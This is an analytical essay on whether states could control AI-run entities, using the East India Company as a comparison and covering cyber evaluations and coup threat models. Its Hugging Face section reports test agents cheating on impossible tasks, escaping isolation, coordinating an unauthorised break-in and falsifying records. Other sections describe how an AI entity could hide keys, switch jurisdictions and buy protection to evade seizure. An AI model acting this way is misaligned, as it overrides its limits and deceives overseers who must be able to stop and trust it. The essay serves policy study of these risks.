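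An organisation with the computing power of a leading developer could not hide. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's own electricity figures that the company uses roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The size of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Anything on this scale needs substations, cooling plant, thousands of tonnes of equipment and a steady stream of contractors, so ministers would know where it was, though they might hesitate to shut it down.

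At the other extreme, the 100 gigabytes that O'Reilly mentions would fit in the memory of two H100 chips, which together draw about as much power as an electric kettle. No one could find such a pair by satellite. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch's list of large sites covers only 26% of the world's AI computing power, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The other 15 million, nearly nine times what OpenAI uses, are mostly in smaller or older data centres. The owners of these chips know where they are but may not know what every customer is running on them.

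Between these extremes, an entity might divide itself among fifty rented server rooms in twenty countries. It could serve customers this way without much difficulty. Training a large new model would be harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and slow links between sites would delay them. An investigator might also trace the entity through any of its fifty landlords or electricity bills, or through the bank account that paid them. It could survive the loss of several sites, but it would find it hard to grow without being noticed.

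The Company's sepoys and Indian taxes were also hard for London to cut off, but they made the Company strong. Small, scattered copies of an AI would be much weaker for now, because a model that fits on two chips is well behind the best models and can do only a limited amount of work at a time.

This protection for the state is likely to weaken. The UK AI Security Institute says the cost of developing a model of any given ability has fallen quickly. It also reported in 2025 that models anyone can download were only four to eight months behind the best private ones. If both trends continue, in a few years two chips in a rented room will be able to do what now takes a large data centre, and the police will have no better way of finding the room.

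## Dissolving an AI-run entity and seizing its money

An AI-run entity that operated from fifty rented server rooms would still have to pay rent on them. A government that could not find the machines might still stop them by seizing the entity's money or dissolving the company that signs the leases. Britain could have done both to the East India Company from London in 1858, and no foreign power offered to shelter its directors.

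Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, treat the state's power to dissolve a company as sufficient control over AI-run companies. A state creates corporations and can dissolve them at its discretion, so in their view the off-switch is "already in place". Their main subject is the harder case of an AI system with the rights of a natural person. They argue that a government could lawfully switch off such a system after a fair procedure, if it stored the system so that someone could restart it later.

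This claim is roughly right about the law, although an American attorney general normally has to persuade a court that there are grounds, such as fraud. But it greatly overstates the control that dissolution gives, because dissolution ends a legal person and leaves the software running. Alexander and Simon concede, in discussing rogue systems generally, that one that resisted could be hard to switch off. Parliament did the reverse to the Company. The Act of 1858 took its territories and troops but left the corporation in existence, and it went on paying dividends until 1874. The Company no longer had the means to fight, so its legal existence hardly mattered.

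### How a dissolution order works

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) notes that only the courts of the place where a company was formed can dissolve it. If a company controlled entirely by software was formed in Delaware, that state's attorney general would have to sue there to dissolve it. California could close the company's shop in San Francisco but could not dissolve the company.

The court papers go to the company's registered agent, usually a commercial firm that receives papers for thousands of companies and does not have to know who controls them. The agent passes the papers to a contact person, who may be someone the software hired. If nobody answers the lawsuit, the state wins by default. Bayern suggests that a founder could prevent a default win by putting a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company. Without such a lawyer, the lack of a human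 officer makes the case easier for the state to win.

If the state wins its case, the company continues to exist during a period called winding up, in which it collects what it is owed, sells its property and pays its creditors. Bayern points out that this can take years, that the company can still sue and defend lawsuits in the meantime, and that an algorithm could be in charge of the process. A sensible court would prevent that by appointing a receiver, a person with legal authority to take over the company's property.

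The receiver then writes to the bank, the landlord and the cloud company. They obey because a judge can fine or imprison people who don't. The receiver would probably close a business like Luna's gift shop within days, and it would make little difference that no human ran it.

Assets abroad are harder to reach. The receiver has to ask a foreign court for help, which may take months or fail. A judge could also order human directors to bring the money home and jail them until they did, but cannot jail software. Jail does not always work. A Pennsylvania court held H. Beatty Chadwick, a lawyer, for 14 years over $2.5 million that he said he had lost overseas, and released him without getting it, though most people give in much sooner.

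If the software still had a server abroad and money it could spend, it could keep operating after the receiver had finished. Unless it had formed another company in the meantime, it would have no company through which to own property or enforce contracts, so suppliers would deal with it at their own risk.

### Changing jurisdiction and hiding the controller

LoPucki argues that a company controlled by software, which he calls an "algorithmic entity", could usually escape before the state dissolved it by changing the law that governs it. He describes four ways to do this without moving any of the company's operations. It can sell everything to a new company elsewhere, merge into a foreign company, or convert itself into one by filing papers. The fourth way is to register in Delaware or Nevada, which let a foreign company continue to exist under its original law as well. If its home government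 turned hostile, the company could give up its old registration and keep the American one.

These methods are widely available. LoPucki examined the law in eight places outside the United States, from the Cayman Islands to Germany, and found that all but China and Japan allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method.

An algorithmic entity could also hide that no human controlled it. A company can be owned through other companies in countries that keep no record of owners, and a hired stand-in can serve as director. In an experiment that LoPucki recounts, J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to form a company for him without certified proof of identity, and 17 were willing. He obtained a Nevada company whose papers did not mention him. He then opened an account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence that showed an old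 address.

LoPucki doubts that governments will fix this, because they compete to sell company registrations, which brought Delaware more than a quarter of its revenue in 2005. He also cited an estimate that a bill requiring companies to name their real owners had a 1 per cent chance of passing Congress. Congress did pass such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the result is close to what LoPucki expected.

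Bayern leaves the general dangers of such entities for another time, but he partly addresses them. He thinks the law should deal with any harm done by a company run by an algorithm, not with its lack of human members, because the state could still act against it. He notes that people already abuse ordinary LLCs, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. Legislatures could also repeal the statutes.

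Bayern had already made the point about repeal in earlier work, and LoPucki had replied that if one legislature changed its law, founders would register their companies somewhere else. Bayern partly concedes this when he concludes that "we probably could not prevent this structure from arising". LoPucki has the better argument on company registration.

But registration matters less than LoPucki's conclusion suggests. He accepts that a government can seize a company's assets within the government's territory, wherever the company is registered. If the owner of a data centre in Virginia re-registers in the Cayman Islands, the data centre is still in Virginia and can still be seized. A government would have much more reason to worry about his argument if the entity could move its wealth as easily as its registration. Whether it can depends on what kind of money it holds.

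### Bank accounts, stablecoins and private keys

Money in a bank is the easiest to seize. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and the bank needs a government licence to operate. A court can order the bank to freeze an account the same day. The United States can often seize money held in foreign banks too, because most banks that handle dollars keep accounts with American banks. If someone deposits the proceeds of a crime in a foreign bank, American law allows prosecutors to seize the same amount from that bank's American account. The foreign bank then has to recover the loss from its customer. Prosecutors can't use this method against a bank that no longer deals in dollars.

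A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar per token. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address on the public ledger that records their tokens. The holder still appears to own the tokens but can't move them. The issuer doesn't need to know who the holder is or which country they are in, so this power is very useful against software. The GENIUS Act, an American law of 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. But a freeze only works if it happens before the holder exchanges the tokens for something else, which software can do in seconds.

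Bitcoin has no issuer. Thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger, and they accept any transfer signed with the right private key, a secret number too large to guess if it was chosen at random. A judge can rule that certain coins belong to the state, but the state can't move them without the key. It has to find the key or wait for the owner to send the coins to an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and will usually obey a court.

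A person can memorise a key or hide it on paper, but an AI-run entity would have to store it on a computer, and police who seized that computer might be able to copy it. The entity could guard against this by requiring signatures from, say, three of five computers in different countries. Any surviving copy of the software that could still produce enough signatures could then move the coins before the police did.

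A large entity could not easily operate on bitcoin alone. Power companies, chip makers and data centre builders mostly want payment through a bank, so an entity that spent billions on computing would have to keep much of its money where a state could freeze it. A small entity that rented a few servers could probably find suppliers who accepted cryptocurrency.

### Sanctions on code that nobody owns

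Tornado Cash is the closest thing to a test of state power against a service that nobody runs. It is a "mixer" on Ethereum, a network that can run programs as well as record payments. Users pay cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address, so an observer can't easily tell whose money is whose. In 2020 its makers permanently gave up the power to change the main pools. Prosecutors say it helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions from a theft linked to North Korean hackers (Protos, *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*).

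In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin at the listed addresses. Many users stayed away, but the pools kept working because nobody could switch them off.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that code is not property if nobody can own it, alter it or keep others from using it. The court also noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 and a year later told Congress that mixers can serve legitimate purposes, as Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports.

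The government has had slightly more success against the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those charges. Storm says he only wrote code and did not control how others used it, while prosecutors say he knowingly helped launderers and profited from them. In April 2026 the judge heard his request for an acquittal but did not rule that day, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

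If there had been no developer to arrest, the government would have had only the sanctions, which it lost in court. But an AI-run entity would be an easier target than Tornado Cash in some ways. The pools are small programs that don't depend on a particular host, because Ethereum's users pay for the computers that run them. A large AI model could not run on Ethereum and would need servers that belong to someone. A company with a bank account and a lease also plainly has property, so the appeals court's reasoning would not protect it.

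### A record seizure and a record theft

In October 2025 the US Justice Department asked a court in Brooklyn to award it about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The department called this the largest forfeiture action in its history and said the coins were the proceeds of fraud and money laundering by Chen Zhi, chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. It accused him of running scam centres with forced labour. Chen had kept the private keys to the coins himself.

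American law allowed prosecutors to bring the case against the coins rather than Chen, so they did not need to arrest him first. They could file it with some confidence because the government already controlled the coins. Chen was still free at the time. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China.

The Justice Department did not explain how it had obtained the keys. Two months before the filing, Arkham, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, had reported that someone took about 127,000 bitcoin in December 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Chen. LuBian's software had apparently chosen its keys from only about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. A Chinese state agency has since accused the United States of carrying out the theft. American officials may instead have obtained the keys later from the thief.

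The legal case could have gone ahead in much the same way with no person to arrest, but whether the government would have had the coins depends on how it got the keys. It did not need Chen if it guessed the keys or took them from someone who had guessed them, but it did need people if it got them from an associate or a seized notebook. A competent AI system would choose its keys securely, so a government should not count on guessing them.

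The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, is a case where the authorities didn't have the keys to the stolen money. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, Ethereum's currency. They had tampered with software that Bybit used to approve transfers, so its staff unknowingly signed away control of the funds. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week.

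Anyone could watch the money move on the public ledgers. The thieves exchanged most of it for bitcoin through services where no operator could, or in some cases would, stop them. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that investigators could still trace about 69 per cent of the money and had lost track of 28 per cent. Exchanges and token issuers had frozen less than 4 per cent (roughly $54 million).

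The outcome would have been nearly the same if no humans had been involved in the theft, because North Korea was never going to hand the thieves over. Arrests might still have helped later, when the bitcoin was exchanged for cash. North Korea wants goods and hard currency, so it needs brokers to make that exchange, and police can sometimes catch them. An AI-run entity that only wanted computing power might be able to pay for it in bitcoin, without using brokers.

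### What the money could buy

An AI-run entity that kept a fortune out of the state's reach could hire people. LoPucki notes that employees could open its bank accounts, meet its customers and appear in court for it. Many countries require a human director or representative, but in most of the places he examined, software could hire such a person, give them instructions and replace them at will. The police could question the people it hired, and investigators told the World Bank that the front men of criminal companies usually confess when confronted. But a front man whom an AI had hired by email might not know where any of its machines were.

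The entity could also pay for a long legal defence. An American company has a right to a lawyer and is protected against unreasonable searches, and since 2010 it has been free to spend money on election campaigns. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to use these rights to oppose laws against them, possibly without anyone knowing who was behind the spending. The Company had shareholders in Parliament, but other members knew who many of them were. Storm has had to ask the public for donations to pay his lawyers, whereas an entity with the proceeds of a Bybit-sized theft could fund a case for decades, if a court let it use the money. Even a case it was bound to lose would give it time to move elsewhere.

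An AI-run entity's most valuable purchase would be a foreign government's protection. North Korea shelters its hackers because they bring in money, and even a poor government with no interest in crime might be attracted by a rich taxpayer that has no voters. That government could license a friendly bank, guard the entity's servers and refuse to recognise foreign receivers. To buy similar protection in 1858, the East India Company's directors would have had to move abroad, and their shareholders would probably not have followed them.

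But the entity would then be within the protector's reach. Local police could seize the servers and perhaps the keys, and the government could charge more for protection whenever it liked. The entity might keep copies of itself and coins in several countries, so that no single government could ruin it, and pay each government monthly, so that protecting it earned more than robbing it. That might work with governments that wanted only money, but it would be much less reliable if the United States or China threatened to punish any country that protected the entity.

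## Cyber strength on each side

In 1857 the Crown had its own regiments and ships, separate from the Company's, to send to India. A government coercing an AI-run entity could send police into a data centre on its own territory, but it might also have to attack machines abroad over computer networks, or defend its own from such attacks. For this it would need hackers, computers and software that did not come from the firms it might have to coerce.

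States already have some cyber strength of their own. The main force of US Cyber Command consists of 133 teams with about 6,200 people. Britain set up a National Cyber Force in 2020, and the signals intelligence agencies of both countries have been breaking into foreign computers for decades. They develop some of their own tools. America's National Security Agency made one without needing an AI developer, but hackers took it, and it helped spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

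As far as outsiders can tell, no government has built an AI model as capable as those of the leading developers. If models come to do most cyber attack and defence, a private company could have the strongest cyber force in the country, even if the state employs thousands of skilled hackers.

### Navies, privateers and companies

The political scientist Florian Egloff compares states' position in cyberspace with their earlier position at sea in *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (2017) and in a later book, *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022). He likens the hackers of armies and intelligence agencies to navies, and ordinary cybercriminals to pirates. He places two groups with looser ties to a state between these. The first is criminals and "patriotic" hackers whom a government uses or tolerates, and he compares them with privateers, private ships that a government licensed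 to attack enemy trade. The second is large technology companies, which he compares with mercantile companies such as the East India Company, which had their own interests and worked sometimes with their home government and sometimes against it.

A state can be powerful for a long time without owning most of the force it uses. Most of the English ships that faced the Spanish Armada in 1588 belonged to private owners. The main European powers agreed to abolish privateering only in 1856, two years before Company rule ended. By then they had large navies and no longer gained much from privateering.

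The comparison with privateers fits AI less well in one respect. A privateer needed a licence to avoid hanging as a pirate, and a court at home to confirm that a captured ship was his to sell. The Company similarly needed its charter. These needs gave governments power over both. An AI-run entity with contracts and property would also need courts, so it resembles a mercantile company. Uncontrolled agents that pursue only computing power are closer to pirates, because they have no licence for a government to revoke.

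### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out a whole cyberattack without help. Its simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

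AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten attempts. The newest results come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published it in July and updated it in August (CAISI, 2026).

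| Model | Released or announced | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| The best American models tested | By July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

An attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. But the simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a way through. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but that the test doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, no model had yet completed a second simulation,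 of an industrial control system. An entity would need to be able to attack such systems to threaten a country's power stations.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded this trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, though AISI was unsure whether the faster pace would last.

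### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber risk and one it had given to no earlier model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working attacks from them.

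An outside test found slightly more modest abilities. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none in the hardest group and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on tasks that involved evading defences, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

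"Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so OpenAI and Irregular may both be right. Both found a large improvement at breaking into ordinary systems, which make up most of the systems a country relies on. The lack of improvement at evasion is more encouraging for states, because defenders who notice an intruder can quickly cut off its access.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on defence. This is probably sensible, but it means a company decided who could use one of the strongest cyber tools in the world. A state that relies on such a tool does not have a cyber force independent of the firm that supplies it.

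### Models that nobody can withdraw

A state could avoid this dependence by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see how the state uses them or take them back, but they are behind the best private models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 short tasks, and CAISI ranked the two models' cyber abilities as similar in a separate assessment.

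The gap between open-weight models and the best models may widen again. AISI cautions that open-weight models had not yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In a test of attacks on Chrome's software, the best models gained the fullest kind of control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 gained it in none. A half-year lag can also matter more than it sounds when abilities double in less time than that.

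Western governments face a further difficulty because Chinese companies made GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model that AISI tested. A British agency could run one of these models on its own machines without the Chinese government's permission, but it would not choose to depend on China for the next version.

An AI-run entity could download the same models. If it rented a private model, the developer could cut it off and would in effect be the state's ally. The state would have a harder time against an entity that had its own copy of a leading private model. The government would then need a comparable model from another developer, much as Robert Clive brought in officers from Madras when those in Bengal resigned. Competition among developers therefore gives the state some protection, as long as at least one is willing to help.

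### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best documented case of uncontrolled agents working together on a large scale. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It also mistakenly gave them some impossible tasks.

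Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could spoil their own results so that the group could learn from them. Together, the agents got further than any could have alone.

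OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 units of Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator access to a computer cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, largely with its own AI tools, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's later technical report. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the work, so it turned to the Chinese model GLM. A government agency could probably negotiate better access, but it would have to do so before an attack.

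Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July and reported it to the police, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it connected this activity to Hugging Face, told the company and began to contain its agents. By then the attack had been over for a week. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why.

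OpenAI concedes that some of the earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to agents in a cyber test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and new agents began sending messages the following day.

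This is strong evidence that owning the machines is not enough to control the software on them. OpenAI could have stopped every one of these agents by ending its run, but the people who could order this did not understand what was happening. Britain's AI Security Institute contained its own, much smaller incident that July soon after its staff understood it, and the outcomes differed mainly because its staff paid closer attention.

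OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, and that Astra behaves better. In tests based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. But in September the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Good results in tests based on one incident therefore offer limited reassurance that a model will avoid other kinds of misconduct.

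The evidence on the agents' conduct has some weaknesses. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of it. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records examined. But the main facts come from two companies with opposing interests as well as from METR.

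The agents' aims are less certain. OpenAI reports that they expected to find models, data and solutions for their tasks at Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

None of these accounts describes anything like a rebellion. The agents made no demands and did not try to keep control of Hugging Face's computers once their tests were over. They ran on OpenAI's machines and had no money or customers of their own. No government tried to stop them, and the target was a company, not a defence ministry. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise an attack before their developer notices. It is much weaker evidence about who would win if a state's cyber forces fought an entity that was trying to survive.

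### Can a cyberattack make anyone obey?

Breaking into a computer also does not by itself make its owner obey. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions and classed the known cases as sabotage, spying or subversion.

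Rid's argument is partly about the definition of "war", and sabotage could do a state great harm even if it doesn't count as war. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) addressed the more important question of what an attacker can gain. Most damage from cyberattacks is temporary, because the victim repairs the systems. To profit from the disruption, an attacker usually has to send soldiers to take something while the victim is weak. Threats are also hard to use, because explaining the attack lets the victim fix the flaw, but without an explanation the victim may not believe the threat. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks mostly help states that are already strong in other ways.

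Several later cases support him. In December 2015 hackers, very probably Russian, cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, and Ukraine made no concessions. In 2022 a criminal group crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies. The government declared a national emergency but refused to pay the ransom. Companies give in more readily. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline down in 2021 after criminals attacked its computers, and paid them about $4.4 million. The ransom was small compared with the cost of staying closed, whereas a government would lose far more by giving up a province or a law.

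The main reply is that countries now depend so heavily on computer networks that an attacker could do enormous harm without violence. Lucas Kello made a version of this argument in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013). AI strengthens it by adding speed and scale. In Gartzke's account, victims have time to recover because skilled attackers are few and must work to find each flaw. Hundreds of AI agents could attack many organisations at once and return as soon as engineers had repaired the damage. An attacker that can easily find new flaws can also reveal one to prove its threats are serious and keep the rest secret.

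This last point is a problem for Gartzke's argument about threats. Astra found two previously unknown flaws in a single set of OpenAI's tests. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more. His point about soldiers is harder to answer. An AI-run entity could black out a city, but it could not occupy the city or collect its taxes, and the government would still have its police and army after power was restored.

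Much of this favours the state. The entity's computers are the nearest thing it has to territory, so a government that breaks into them can copy its records, take its keys or shut it down, and can then send police to seize the machines if they are within reach. But the entity may only want the government to leave it alone, in which case it just has to make coercion more damaging than the government is willing to accept. In the bargaining model described earlier, a cyberattack could do this by making fighting more damaging for the state, even if it didn't improve the entity's chance of winning.

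### RAND's exercise

To coerce an attacker, a government also has to know who the attacker is. Hugging Face learned whose agents it had shut out only because OpenAI told it, a week later. RAND ran an exercise to test how American officials might handle the same uncertainty in a far worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025.

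Each run lasted two hours. The participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND counted 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

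In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants found that their best responses depended on who it was. If China had done it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If uncontrolled agents had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop them from spreading.

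Participants could hardly ask China for help while preparing for war with it. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These would limit the damage but not coerce anyone. Participants also said that fear of further attacks would push them to act more aggressively, which would be especially dangerous if they had blamed the wrong country.

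The second turn took place a week later. Investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled agents were responsible, and the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. Participants asked for help in understanding those goals so that they could try to communicate with the agents. Without that knowledge, a government could still try to destroy the agents, but it would not know what threat or offer might make them stop. The British government, by contrast, knew what the Company's directors wanted because they had set out their wishes in a petition.

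Many participants in RAND's exercise thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread worldwide. This is weak evidence about what real agents could do, because RAND's designers wrote that spread into the scenario. They built the exercise to find gaps in American preparations, and its results are more useful for that.

One of these gaps directly affects whether the state has a force of its own. Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its origin and develop countermeasures. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for private firms, so the government might have to ask AI developers for help. It would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

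## Automated forces and the loyalty of soldiers

An AI-run entity would need something like soldiers to hold a city. The Company's soldiers were people, which limited how it could use them. If the directors had ordered their army to fight the Crown in 1858, British officers who owed allegiance to the Queen would have had to relay the order. The sepoys had much weaker ties to the Crown, but the Company relied on British officers to lead them.

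Soldiers could refuse orders from the Company or the Crown. The Madras officers defied the Company in 1809, and in 1859 the Crown could not be sure that its troops would fire on the men of the White Mutiny. But soldiers' allegiance restrained the Company more than the Crown, since no group of officers is known to have offered to fight the Crown for the Company.

### Replacing the soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint on anyone who commands force. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to help. AI systems that did all this work might obey a single person. A head of state could openly insist that military robots put his orders first. The head of an AI developer could have its models trained to be secretly loyal to him, and armies might then buy weapons that run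 on them. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to hack an army's machines.

These dangers all depend on the state having already automated much of its army. Davidson and colleagues also describe a danger that doesn't depend on this, in which a company builds its own army. In their example, a firm's AI systems replace its employees and fill its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the firm, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders. They write that today the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down long before it was a threat, because building one takes many people and a long time. Their argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which they accept is far beyond what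 existed when they wrote.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because states have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even autocrats have therefore had to keep many of their people reasonably content. A government can't mistreat its police and soldiers too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. The paper compares a state that no longer needs its people to one that lives on oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them.

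Automation would remove the restraint only if four things were true. The people who carry out violence must actually restrain those who give the orders. Machines must be able to replace nearly everyone who carries out the orders, including those who build, load and repair the weapons. The machines must obey whoever controls them, even when an order is illegal. And the controller must acquire enough machines before anyone can stop it.

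A government has an advantage in the last of these, since it already has an army and can lawfully buy weapons for it. An AI-run entity would have to build or capture its force while the state still had its own, but it would need fewer people to agree. The police could arrest a chief executive who planned a coup, or he might lose his nerve. An AI-run entity has no such person at the top, so if machines also did its fighting, nobody in the organisation would owe the state allegiance.

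It is unclear whether soldiers restrain their commanders as much as the argument requires. The Madras officers refused orders because they wanted to protect their income, and soldiers have obeyed many terrible orders. Coups have also needed few willing people. Davidson and colleagues mention one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that took 60 soldiers and one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten. Both succeeded because the rest of the army did nothing. The restraint therefore depends less on how many people a plotter can recruit than on whether everyone else will stop him, and a state with automated forces might be better at stopping him.

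Machines also don't have to obey every order. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, which would amount to an oath of allegiance written into software. They warn that commanders may not trust a machine to decide which orders are legal, and that anyone with a better AI model could search for an argument that persuades the machine to comply.

### Who owns and runs the drones

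Weapons that choose their own targets have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. It was probably the first time fully autonomous drones had killed anyone.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent about six drones towards a petrol station without choosing a target. The drones had no radio link. The software on one drone most likely aimed it at some propane tanks, but it missed and hit a block of flats. Two of the drones contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs as little as $249 and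 is sold to students and start-ups.

This is still unusual. Normally an operator picks the target, and software guides the drone for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with this guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decided when to use it.

Most of these weapons belong to armies, but they are cheap enough for others to buy. According to Fair Observer's *The Future of AI-Enabled Drone Warfare After the US–Iran Conflict*, the LUCAS attack drone, which the United States first used in its 2026 war with Iran, costs about $35,000, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs over $2.5 million. Armed groups in several countries already use drones. An entity with a fraction of the money stolen from Bybit could buy thousands of LUCAS drones, if someone would sell them.

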